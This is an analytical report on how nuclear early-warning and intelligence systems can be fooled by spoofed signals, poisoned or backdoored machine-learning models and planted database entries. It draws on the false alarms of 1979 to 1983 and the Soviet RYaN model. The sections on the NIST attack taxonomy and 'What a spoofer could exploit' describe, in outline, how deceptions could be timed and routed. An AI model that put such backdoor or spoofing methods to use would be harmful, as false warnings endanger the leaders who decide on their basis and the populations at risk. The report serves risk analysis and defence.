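# Data poisoning and spoofing of nuclear intelligence and early-warning systems

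## How nuclear warning and surveillance work, and how their data can be falsified

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Early warning usually refers to the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is broader and slower, and covers the collection and analysis of information about another state's forces in peace and war. Both supply information to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders about nuclear weapons.

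An opponent can falsify the data that these systems rely on. Spoofing means sending false signals to a sensor or data feed while it is in use, so that it treats them as real. Data poisoning means corrupting the data used to train a model, so that it later makes errors. Militaries have long used decoys to spoof sensors, but poisoning became possible once they began to sort images and signals with machine learning, software that derives its own rules from examples. In either case, people may still make the final decision, but they base it on false information.

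### Warning of a launch

Most public detail about warning concerns the United States, so the timings here are for US systems. A large ballistic missile burns its engines for the first four to seven minutes of flight, and infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to command centres, where crews judge whether it is real. Radars detect the missile later, in mid-flight. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline for a Russian attack with land-based missiles, and the table condenses it.

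| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the exhaust plume and transmits the detection to warning crews |
| 4 | Crews report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
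| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, crews confirm the attack, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives the order, the Pentagon transmits it, and missile crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

That leaves the president about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, puts it at two or three at best. The figures differ because each estimate sets aside a different share of the half hour for checking the warning and launching the US missiles. All of them are for an attack from Russian territory. A missile from a submarine near the US coast might arrive in half the time, according to the Congressional Research Service, and on Blair's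 schedule it would land while the president was still deliberating. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have even less time.

Because one sensor can be wrong, the United States requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack warning, a rule called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes it as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as infrared satellites and radar. Something that fools a heat sensor will probably not fool a radar in the same way at the same time.

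Accounts differ on how early the rule applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timeline, officers call the president before the radars have detected anything. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of US launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, likewise writes that the president would learn of a possible attack within minutes of launch and could order retaliation before the ground radars report. The rule may govern the formal assessment, with the telephone calls made before that assessment is complete. Either way, radar confirmation comes no sooner than about ten minutes after launch, when the president's time to decide has already begun.

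A warning crew can make two opposite mistakes. A false positive reports an attack that does not exist, and a false negative overlooks one that does. Reducing one tends to increase the other, since a sensor set to catch fainter launches will also catch more reflected sunlight. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, went through a 2011 US warning manual that his institute had obtained under freedom-of-information law. The manual splits the work into three tasks:

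- detection, which means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion against background noise such as the aurora and solar glare;
- discrimination, which means deciding whether the event threatens anyone the system protects;
- notification, which means passing the result to command centres.

According to the manual, operators can adjust the rate of false reports for each task but "can never" eliminate them. The manual also sets the balance between speed and false reports differently for different users. Warning of an attack on the United States must be unambiguous. Commanders in a regional war face missiles with much shorter flights, so they have accepted more false reports in exchange for faster warning.

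### Slower intelligence about forces and intentions

Analysts use the other stream of information to judge where the opponent's missiles and submarines are, whether their crews are on higher alert than last week, and whether the leadership intends to use these forces. The evidence comes from satellite photographs, intercepted signals, tracks of ships and aircraft, and open sources such as the press. They work through it over hours, days or months and record the results in databases of forces and possible targets.

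Surveillance depends far more on interpretation than early warning does. An exhaust plume has few innocent explanations, but a missile truck missing from its garage could be on an exercise, under repair or being prepared for war. Unlike warning crews, analysts usually have time to check a doubtful item. But a mistake that survives the first check can stay in a database for years, and later judgements will build on it.

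Slower intelligence can affect how people interpret early-warning data. Knight-Boyle writes that a launch report is more likely to reach the president if other intelligence supports it, and especially if the United States is already in a crisis with the suspected attacker. Saltini and colleagues describe software that compares new missile tracks with intelligence databases to judge whether an alert is genuine. People will probably dismiss a doubtful flash as a glitch on a quiet day, but take it more seriously in a week when analysts have reported submarines leaving port. An opponent who cannot interfere with a warning satellite may therefore still change how people read its signals by falsifying the slower intelligence beforehand.

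### What software already does, and what machine learning adds

Computers have done much of this work for decades. Saltini and colleagues list the main jobs: combining data from many sensors, raising an alert when a reading passes a preset threshold, calculating a missile's path and time to impact, tracking the readiness of a country's own forces, and presenting options to commanders. Human crews check the output, but computers do most of the calculations because missile flight times are short.

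Those older programs mostly follow rules that an engineer wrote and other engineers can read and test. For example, a program might raise an alert if the heat reading exceeds a certain value and the object moves along a ballistic path. A machine-learning model has no written rule for what a missile launcher looks like. Its developers show it many labelled photographs, and it adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This lets a model handle tasks for which nobody can write a good rule, such as spotting a half-hidden vehicle in a forest or telling a warhead from a decoy. It also allows anyone who can influence the photographs or labels to change what the model learns.

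*Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out a serious argument that AI could reduce both false positives and false negatives by processing far more data in a short time. Pessimists point to false alarms from automated warning systems during the Cold War and to failures of automated systems elsewhere. The optimists' argument concerns accuracy when no one is manipulating the data, so it applies less to cases where someone is trying to mislead the model.

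Experts disagreed about how far AI had entered this chain by 2025. Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration into US NC3 was under way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, but called its use in the systems around NC3 "all but certain". These systems include the intelligence tools and conventional sensors whose output also reaches nuclear decision-makers, who may not know that a model helped to produce it.

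### Where false data can enter

In a hypothetical example, a satellite photographs a base that houses a dozen truck-mounted nuclear missiles. The satellite radios the picture to a ground station, and a model counts the launchers. Other software compares the count with earlier records and intercepted signals. An analyst then writes an assessment, and a leader reads two lines of it.

An opponent can falsify data at the sensor by supplying a decoy or a false signal. Soldiers can park an inflatable launcher where a real one stood, and the satellite will photograph it accurately. A transmitter can broadcast the position of a ship that is not there. Spoofing leaves the victim with data that looks normal, whereas blinding a sensor with a laser removes data, and the victim can usually tell that something is missing.

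An intruder can alter data in transit, for example by replacing today's photograph with last week's between the ground station and the analyst. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, also lists disabling data relays as a way to attack AI-enabled surveillance, but operators would notice a dead relay, as they would a blinded sensor.

Machine learning opens new routes of attack at the processing stage. The US standards agency, whose terms are standard in the field, classifies these attacks by when they happen (NIST, 2025). In a data poisoning attack, the adversary inserts or modifies training examples. For example, someone could add pictures of launchers labelled as fuel trucks to the training set, so that the finished model undercounts launchers. In an evasion attack, the adversary leaves the model unchanged but alters an object or image so that the trained model misreads it. A pattern painted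 on a launcher's roof, for instance, could make the model report a bus.

A backdoor attack combines data poisoning with spoofing. The attacker poisons the model so that it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present, which ordinary tests are likely to miss. A model with a backdoor might count launchers correctly in every test and then ignore any launcher with a certain marking on its cab. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model sees in use. That makes them harder to mount, but they would appeal to a nuclear-armed state because the attacker can choose when the error occurs.

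At a later stage, software combines the launcher count with other sources, and an opponent may plant a false entry in a database. Even if the sensors and the model are working properly, an intruder could edit a record so that two of the base's launchers appear to belong to another base. Every later photograph that correctly shows them at the first base would then be filed as showing a visit.

Analysts also read the news, which can include fabricated public reports. These are false stories, documents, images or recordings released openly so that they reach analysts and leaders. Releasing one requires no access to any military system. Shanahan gives the example of deepfake audio or video in which a political or military leader appears to make a statement about a crisis. The same report can reach an analyst through the press, an ally's summary and a monitoring program, and look like three sources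 that agree.

The two lines the leader reads include none of this history. Shanahan's main fear is that AI throughout the chain will create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of events. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to that false confidence, and time pressure strengthens the bias. An error in one model can also become the input of the next.

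These routes differ greatly in what an attacker needs. A canvas launcher or a forged video costs little and requires no intrusion. Changing a training set or a database requires access to it, directly or through a supplier. Some evasion attacks fall in between, because according to NIST an attacker may need only to submit inputs to a model and see its answers. A state that keeps its networks well sealed has therefore protected the middle of the chain more than its two ends. Even in the middle, it can't be certain that its defences will hold. Parts of modern cryptography have been proven secure under stated conditions, but NIST reports no comparable proofs for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and most defences rest on evidence that they seem to work in practice.

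### Errors that nobody planned

Warning systems can also fail without an attack. Sunlight glints off cloud, a component fails, an operator misreads a screen, or a model performs badly on winter photographs because its developers trained it on summer ones. NIST's taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks and excludes such flaws, including plain inaccuracy. Discussions of military AI often don't separate accidental failures from deliberate attacks. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of essays in the Texas National Security Review, lists deliberate data poisoning with accidental bias and poor training data as failures that may lead to conflict.

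The distinction between accidental and deliberate false data matters a good deal for estimating risk, although it makes sense for the officer on duty to group them together, because a false launch report looks much the same whatever caused it. Glare occurs regardless of political tensions and is unlikely to fool a satellite and a radar at the same time. An opponent can choose when to act, can try to falsify both sources so that they agree, and can study which errors the victim's crews have learned to dismiss. A system's record against accidents is therefore only weak evidence of how it would withstand an attack. Similarly, a past accident shows how false data can affect people under pressure, but not that anyone could produce the same data on purpose.

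### Second strikes, launch on warning and crisis stability

The effect of false data depends on what a state believes it would lose by waiting. A state with second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This deters attackers, who know that enough weapons will survive to do them unacceptable damage. Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, threaten this capability. States protect it by hiding weapons in submarines or on trucks, dispersing bombers, and hardening silos.

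They can also plan to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. (The United States calls its version launch under attack.) This option protects silo-based missiles from destruction on the ground, and it is the reason for the hurried schedule in Blair's table. It also makes the decision to fight a nuclear war depend on the warning system, because no warhead has yet landed to prove the attack is real.

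The Congressional Research Service summarises the dispute. Critics point to several false warnings during the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch so quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president is free to wait anyway, since submarines would survive, and that no president is likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They add that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The defenders' case relies on the data being ambiguous, and a deception would aim to remove that ambiguity.

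Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis has reason to use nuclear weapons first. It depends largely on how likely each side thinks the other is to attack soon, and on how much worse it thinks striking second would be than striking first. If both sides have secure submarines, striking second is hardly worse, so even a leader who expects an attack gains little by striking first. If one side's forces look vulnerable, the same expectation could prompt a first strike. False data can change either belief without changing the other.

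Nuclear and conventional missions can share sensors, networks or weapons, which is known as entanglement. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, SIPRI, 2025) notes that the United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An opponent might interfere with such a satellite to win a conventional battle, and the victim might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack.

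### Four effects of false data

Falsified data can upset deterrence in four ways, and the cases that follow differ mainly in which of these they bear on.

The best-known error is the false alarm, a report of an attack that is not happening. On the fast stream, a false alarm is dangerous because launch on warning gives the president only minutes to decide whether to fire missiles that cannot be recalled. The slow stream can also produce a false alarm, in the form of a mistaken assessment that the opponent is preparing to strike, even when no missile launch has been reported. SIPRI observes that a state which believes a nuclear attack is imminent may see a pre-emptive strike as its best option.

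The reverse is a missed attack, in which the warning system fails to report a real strike or reports it too late, making a nuclear first strike more likely to succeed. Deception can help the attacker even if it only delays detection. In Blair's timeline, five extra minutes of doubt would cut the president's deliberation from seven minutes to two. Some weapons may not need deception. Blair expects that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection throughout their flight. How much a missed attack matters again depends on second-strike capability. It would be a catastrophe for a state with missile submarines at sea, but that state could still retaliate, whereas a state with a few missiles at known sites could lose its deterrent.

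False confidence that a first strike would succeed is a less familiar danger, and it arises almost wholly from the slow stream. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) warn that AI which improves the tracking of mobile launchers could make an opponent's deterrent less survivable and so create an incentive for nuclear use in a crisis. False tracking data can create the same incentive if they are believed. Suppose a state has 40 mobile launchers (all the numbers here are invented). Its rival's database appears to locate 38 of them, and the rival expects to destroy nine in ten of those it targets. That would leave about 6 launchers, and the rival might hope that missile defences could stop their missiles. If 10 of the 38 entries are decoys, however, the strike would destroy only about 25 real launchers, and 15 would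 survive to retaliate.

The decoys in that example protect the defender's launchers, but they deter the rival only if it suspects that they exist. If they fool the rival completely, it will be bolder than if it knew the truth. There is also a danger that the defender will believe a claim that its rival can track everything, and start to consider firing its launchers before it loses them.

A state's loss of trust in its own systems is the hardest effect to predict. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, concludes that cyberattacks that exploit trust in data to degrade decision-making carry the greatest risk of escalation. It describes a common scholarly argument that a state which no longer trusts its second-strike capability or its view of events may strike first rather than risk losing the ability to strike at all. The risk is highest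 for a weaker state with a small arsenal, and the article gives North Korea as an example.

The same article reviews a good deal of evidence for restraint from studies of past cyber operations, war games and survey experiments. This research has not found that cyberattacks make crises more violent, and it suggests that they sometimes calm them. Whether that finding applies to nuclear warning is uncertain, since few of the recorded operations threatened anything a state would regard as its last line of defence. Doubt about warning data might also lead a leader to wait. An officer who distrusts the screen is less likely to pass on any alarm, whether false or real. Whether a leader waits probably depends on how many of the state's weapons would survive an attack, because that determines how dangerous a mistake would be. A state that finds an intruder in its warning network and cannot establish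 what the intruder changed has reason to doubt all its data, even if none was falsified.

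## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On several days between November 1979 and September 1983, officers in US and Soviet command centres saw false warnings of nuclear attack on their screens. Although all of these alarms were accidents, they are still the best evidence on how crews treat false warning data. The American cases are well documented because officials wrote detailed accounts for the president soon afterwards, and the government has since declassified many of them.

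The US warning network had four main command posts. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a US–Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, processed the data from every satellite and radar and sent its results to the other three: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater's (1980) report to their Senate colleagues, explains that the satellites and the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC who saw a submarine attack on the NORAD display could therefore check it against the direct feed. Data from the other radars, including those that would track missiles from Soviet territory, reached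 SAC only through NORAD.

When something looked odd, the posts held a telephone conference at one of three levels. A missile display conference connected the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and set off some precautions. A missile attack conference, the last level, would have included the president. Nobody had called one by October 1980.

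### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass missile raid. The data came from a scenario for testing the command's new computers and had somehow entered the live warning display. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in a top-secret memo that the display had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and that NORAD's staff could not at first tell that they were false. The memo is attached to a White House cover note, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) contrasts the episode with earlier glitches. The screens showed a plausible all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos, as one would expect from data written to simulate one.

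Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes for the flow of test data and eight until NORAD formally assessed that there was no attack. Brown's figure and the eight-minute figure may refer to different decisions.

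Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Some popular accounts describe a larger response. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), for example, reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he also listed the aircraft launches among the things that had gone wrong, so his account is probably more accurate.

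The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office.

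Brown also assured Carter that new rules on testing had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence, but similar errors occurred four months later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March 1980 a radar computer treated a simulated target as real, and that the next day a ground station in Australia sent out test data as real because a switch was in the wrong position. No forces reacted to either error. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice, so they recognised the mistake at once.

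### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other posts to check its lines to them. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In the early summer of 1980, a faulty chip in the communications equipment began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. NORAD began an investigation, but nobody raised an alert. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count reached 200, as Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty officer still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their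 engines, as the rules then required on any indication of attack. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed nothing, and its staff could not see what their equipment was sending out. Even so, Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers.

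Oddly, the response then became more serious. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology (Budura, 1980), puts the first conference 14 minutes after the first false display. Ten minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level set off precautions of its own. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for hours, though the alert itself lasted 33 minutes.

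NORAD installed software to catch the error and ran the same equipment again to try to reproduce it. The error recurred on 6 June, and the new software failed to stop the false messages. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the reserve centre's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed six. Bomber crews started their engines again, and SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. GAO appears to be mistaken in listing this incident among the threat assessment conferences. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that the response stayed below that level.

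The official explanation, a faulty chip, is probably right, but it leaves some details unexplained. Neither 9,000 nor six contains a 2, and Brown later told a surprised Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again.

Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recalled Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, telling him about a false alarm during these months. An aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, called again to report 2,200, and called a third time to cancel the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that exercise tapes caused the alarm. But the alarm of 3 June 1980 also came at about that hour, so Gates may have merged the two events. None of the official accounts includes his missile counts.

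### The Oko alarm, 1983

The Soviet case is more famous but much less well documented, and the record depends heavily on what one officer said years later. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer indicated a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. His screen turned bright red and an alarm sounded. Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, but he decided it was false.

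The decision came at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) adds that the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe and that NATO was organising a military exercise.

According to Physics Today, Petrov doubted the alarm because he expected a real American first strike to use far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual. He knew the system better than most duty officers would have. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his working time on the software for Oko, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. The usual explanation of the alarm is that the satellite mistook sunlight for missile exhaust. Real missiles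 would have come into radar range some minutes after launch, so the doubt could have lasted roughly that long. There is no public record of Soviet forces moving in response.

Popular accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. *The Petrov Incident* (bad.technology), for instance, says that passing on the alert would have triggered immediate retaliation. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes a different view from Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who argues that nobody would have launched missiles on that information. Petrov's post was low in the chain, with at least three more command centres above it, the last of them the General Staff, and one of these would have recognised the error. Even if they had all missed it, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, and the missiles would have stayed in their silos until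 sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If Podvig is right, Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but the outcome didn't depend on it alone.

### How far an alarm should change a crew's mind

Petrov weighed the alarm against how likely an attack was and how often the satellites made mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same with numbers:

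odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of an attack at a given moment are 1 in 100,000, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is none. An alarm is then 990 times as likely if there is an attack as if there is none (0.99 ÷ 0.001). Multiplying the starting odds by 990 gives about 1 in 100, so the chance of an attack after one alarm is only about 1%, because attacks are so rare. Ten million such moments would include about 100 attacks and produce 99 true alarms and almost 10,000 false ones.

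A second alarm from an independent sensor multiplies the odds by 990 again, to nearly 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance of an attack. This is the argument for dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule. In a crisis, though, the chance of an attack before any alarm may be 1 in 100, and a single alarm then raises it to about 91%.

| What the crew sees | Chance of attack, calm period (starting odds 1 in 100,000) | Chance of attack, crisis (starting odds 1 in 100) |
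|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no word yet from the second sensor | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, second sensor working but silent | 0.01% | 9% |
| Two independent alarms | 91% | 99.99% |

The middle row roughly matches what officers faced in 1979 and 1980, when a display showed missiles but the sensors detected none. That combination all but rules out an attack in a calm period, but in a crisis it leaves a 9% chance of one, which a president might find very hard to ignore.

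The false alarm of 3 October 1979, five weeks before the November one, originated in a sensor. In the early hours, a radar on the US west coast reported that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described listening to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Strictly, the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and Brown into the call, but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Waiting for impact is a very reliable way to check a warning, but a country that plans to launch on warning can't use it.

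### What a spoofer could exploit

The table suggests why timing would matter to someone planning a deception. One false alarm on a quiet day would achieve little, but in a crisis, a false alarm from a single sensor might be as convincing as warnings from two sensors in peacetime, at least until the second sensor reported.

A second alarm is much weaker confirmation of an attack if both alarms depend on one component. Suppose both sensors send their data through the same computer, which produces a false attack on both channels once in 10,000 occasions, a tenth as often as either sensor gives a false alarm on its own. Two alarms in a calm period now imply about a 9% chance of attack, down from 91%. Although the shared computer is more reliable than the sensors, it causes nearly all the false double alarms. A crew that doesn't know about the shared computer will still believe the higher figure.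 If an intruder controls that computer, the second alarm provides no further evidence of an attack.

In 1979 and 1980 the false data entered after the sensors, so the direct feeds from the sensors bypassed the fault. If a deception had entered before the routes split, the direct feeds would have carried it too and could not have exposed it. Engineers can also easily remove a check without meaning to, as the emergency repair of June 1980 shows. NORAD switched to a backup computer, and Brown told Carter that all the command posts would now receive the same information. Disagreement between the posts had been one of the three clues that exposed the error. With the new arrangement, a fault in the backup might have shown every post the same false attack.

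An attacker could also avoid the other flaws that showed these alarms were false. The faulty chip in 1980 produced nonsensical missile counts, and the five missiles reported in 1983 were too few to make much sense as a first strike. The 1979 test scenario had neither flaw. A spoofer would want data like that scenario, delivered through the sensors or through something they both shared, at a time as tense as the week of Petrov's alarm.

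Crews who suspect such a trick are less likely to be fooled by a false attack, but they are also less likely to believe a real one. Suppose that in a crisis they think there is a 1% chance that an opponent is faking the data from both sensors. Two alarms that would otherwise make an attack almost certain now put its probability at about 50%. Hart and Goldwater raised a version of this problem in 1980, when they asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed a run of stray data. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a true one. Nobody acted on the six-second display of 28 May, which suggests how a habit of ignoring alarms could form.

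### Good safeguards or good luck

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. People corrected the machines' errors, and starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse. The wider record supports them. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter of seven false alarms since 1960. In each case, NORAD's commander had reported no confidence that the attack was real. In the eighteen months to June 1980, the posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, but only four threat assessment conferences.

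Others thought the false warnings were more dangerous. GAO wrote in 1981 that they had nearly caused an international crisis, and testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained in 1979 of complacency about false alerts. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes when the design of the command system was at fault. He thinks the same alarms could have had worse results if they had coincided with a political crisis or Soviet missile tests.

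The chip failure could well have coincided with real missile launches. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during an exercise, and one appeared for a time to be heading for the United States, which led to a threat assessment conference. Had the chip failed that day, the officers at SAC would have seen real launches on the direct feed.

The two readings are partly about different things. The human checks worked every time, usually within minutes, so it is hard to argue that only luck prevented a war in 1979 or 1980. Efforts to prevent false data were much less successful. Brown's assurance proved wrong in March, and the software patch failed in June. False events were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. Luck mattered most in the circumstances in which the checks took place.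 None of the American alarms came during an acute superpower crisis, and each time working sensors contradicted the screens. The 1983 alarm came at a tenser time, but the screen showed only five missiles, and the officer on duty knew the software's weaknesses.

Some of the repairs addressed the causes of the false warnings. NORAD stopped using the attack format for its line checks and installed a display of what it was sending out. SAC's duty officer no longer had to alert the bombers at every indication of attack, and under most conditions now compared NORAD's data with the direct feed first. The comparison takes a little time and makes the direct feed a more valuable target.

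Neither government could see how the other's safeguards worked. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that a false signal of attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger" (*Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, 1979). US officials drafted a dismissive reply. They were about to ask their European allies to accept new nuclear missiles, and the State Department warned that Moscow might use the incident to cast doubt on American control (*Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, 1979). But a US alert could itself become warning data for Soviet crews, who would see bombers preparing to leave without knowing why. After the June alarms, reporters asked a Pentagon official whether that could set off a chain reaction. The official could not assure them that it wouldn't, and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American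 ones.

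## RYaN, the Soviet computer model for predicting a nuclear attack

In the same years, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was looking for a way to predict a US attack before any missile was launched. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, presented the programme, RYaN, to a closed KGB conference in May 1981. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". RYaN is probably the earliest well-documented attempt to automate strategic nuclear intelligence. It used intelligence gathered slowly over time rather than launch warnings, and it could be wrong even if no enemy had falsified the data.

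Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 and expected even less warning of the next one. NATO planned to station new Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983. The Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. They overestimated the missile's range, which fell short of Moscow. The study remained secret until 2015 and is the main source on the computer model.

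### A score for Soviet strength

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and had it running by about the end of the decade. It measured what Soviet theorists called the correlation of forces, meaning the overall balance of military, economic and political power, rather than looking for missiles or troop movements. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so they treated a falling score as a warning.

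The database held about 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, received the results every month.

| Score | Meaning in the model |
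|---|---|
| 100 | Combined power of the United States (fixed) |
| 70 | Soviet Union safe, with a desirable margin |
| 60 | Soviet Union safe against a US first strike |
| 45 | Calculated Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Board also reports a claim, from a source whose name is redacted, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But it found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, and it called the model's influence on the leadership "not clear". It suspected that the numbers had some influence, since almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers.

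The score may have been roughly right, as the Soviet economy was falling behind. The model's weak point was its assumption linking Soviet weakness to an American attack, which it had no way of testing. By 1984 the Soviet Union stood 15 points below the level its own experts considered safe, and no attack had come. The Board does not mention anyone revising the thresholds as a result.

### The signs officers had to report

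Officers abroad had to look for more direct evidence. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London station seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, summarised in *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer). The officers were to locate evacuation sites, check blood bank stocks, and watch nuclear decision-makers, church leaders and bankers. The full catalogue eventually listed 292 indicators in five groups: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) gives examples including a full car park at the White House, officials abruptly leaving a dinner at the same time, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

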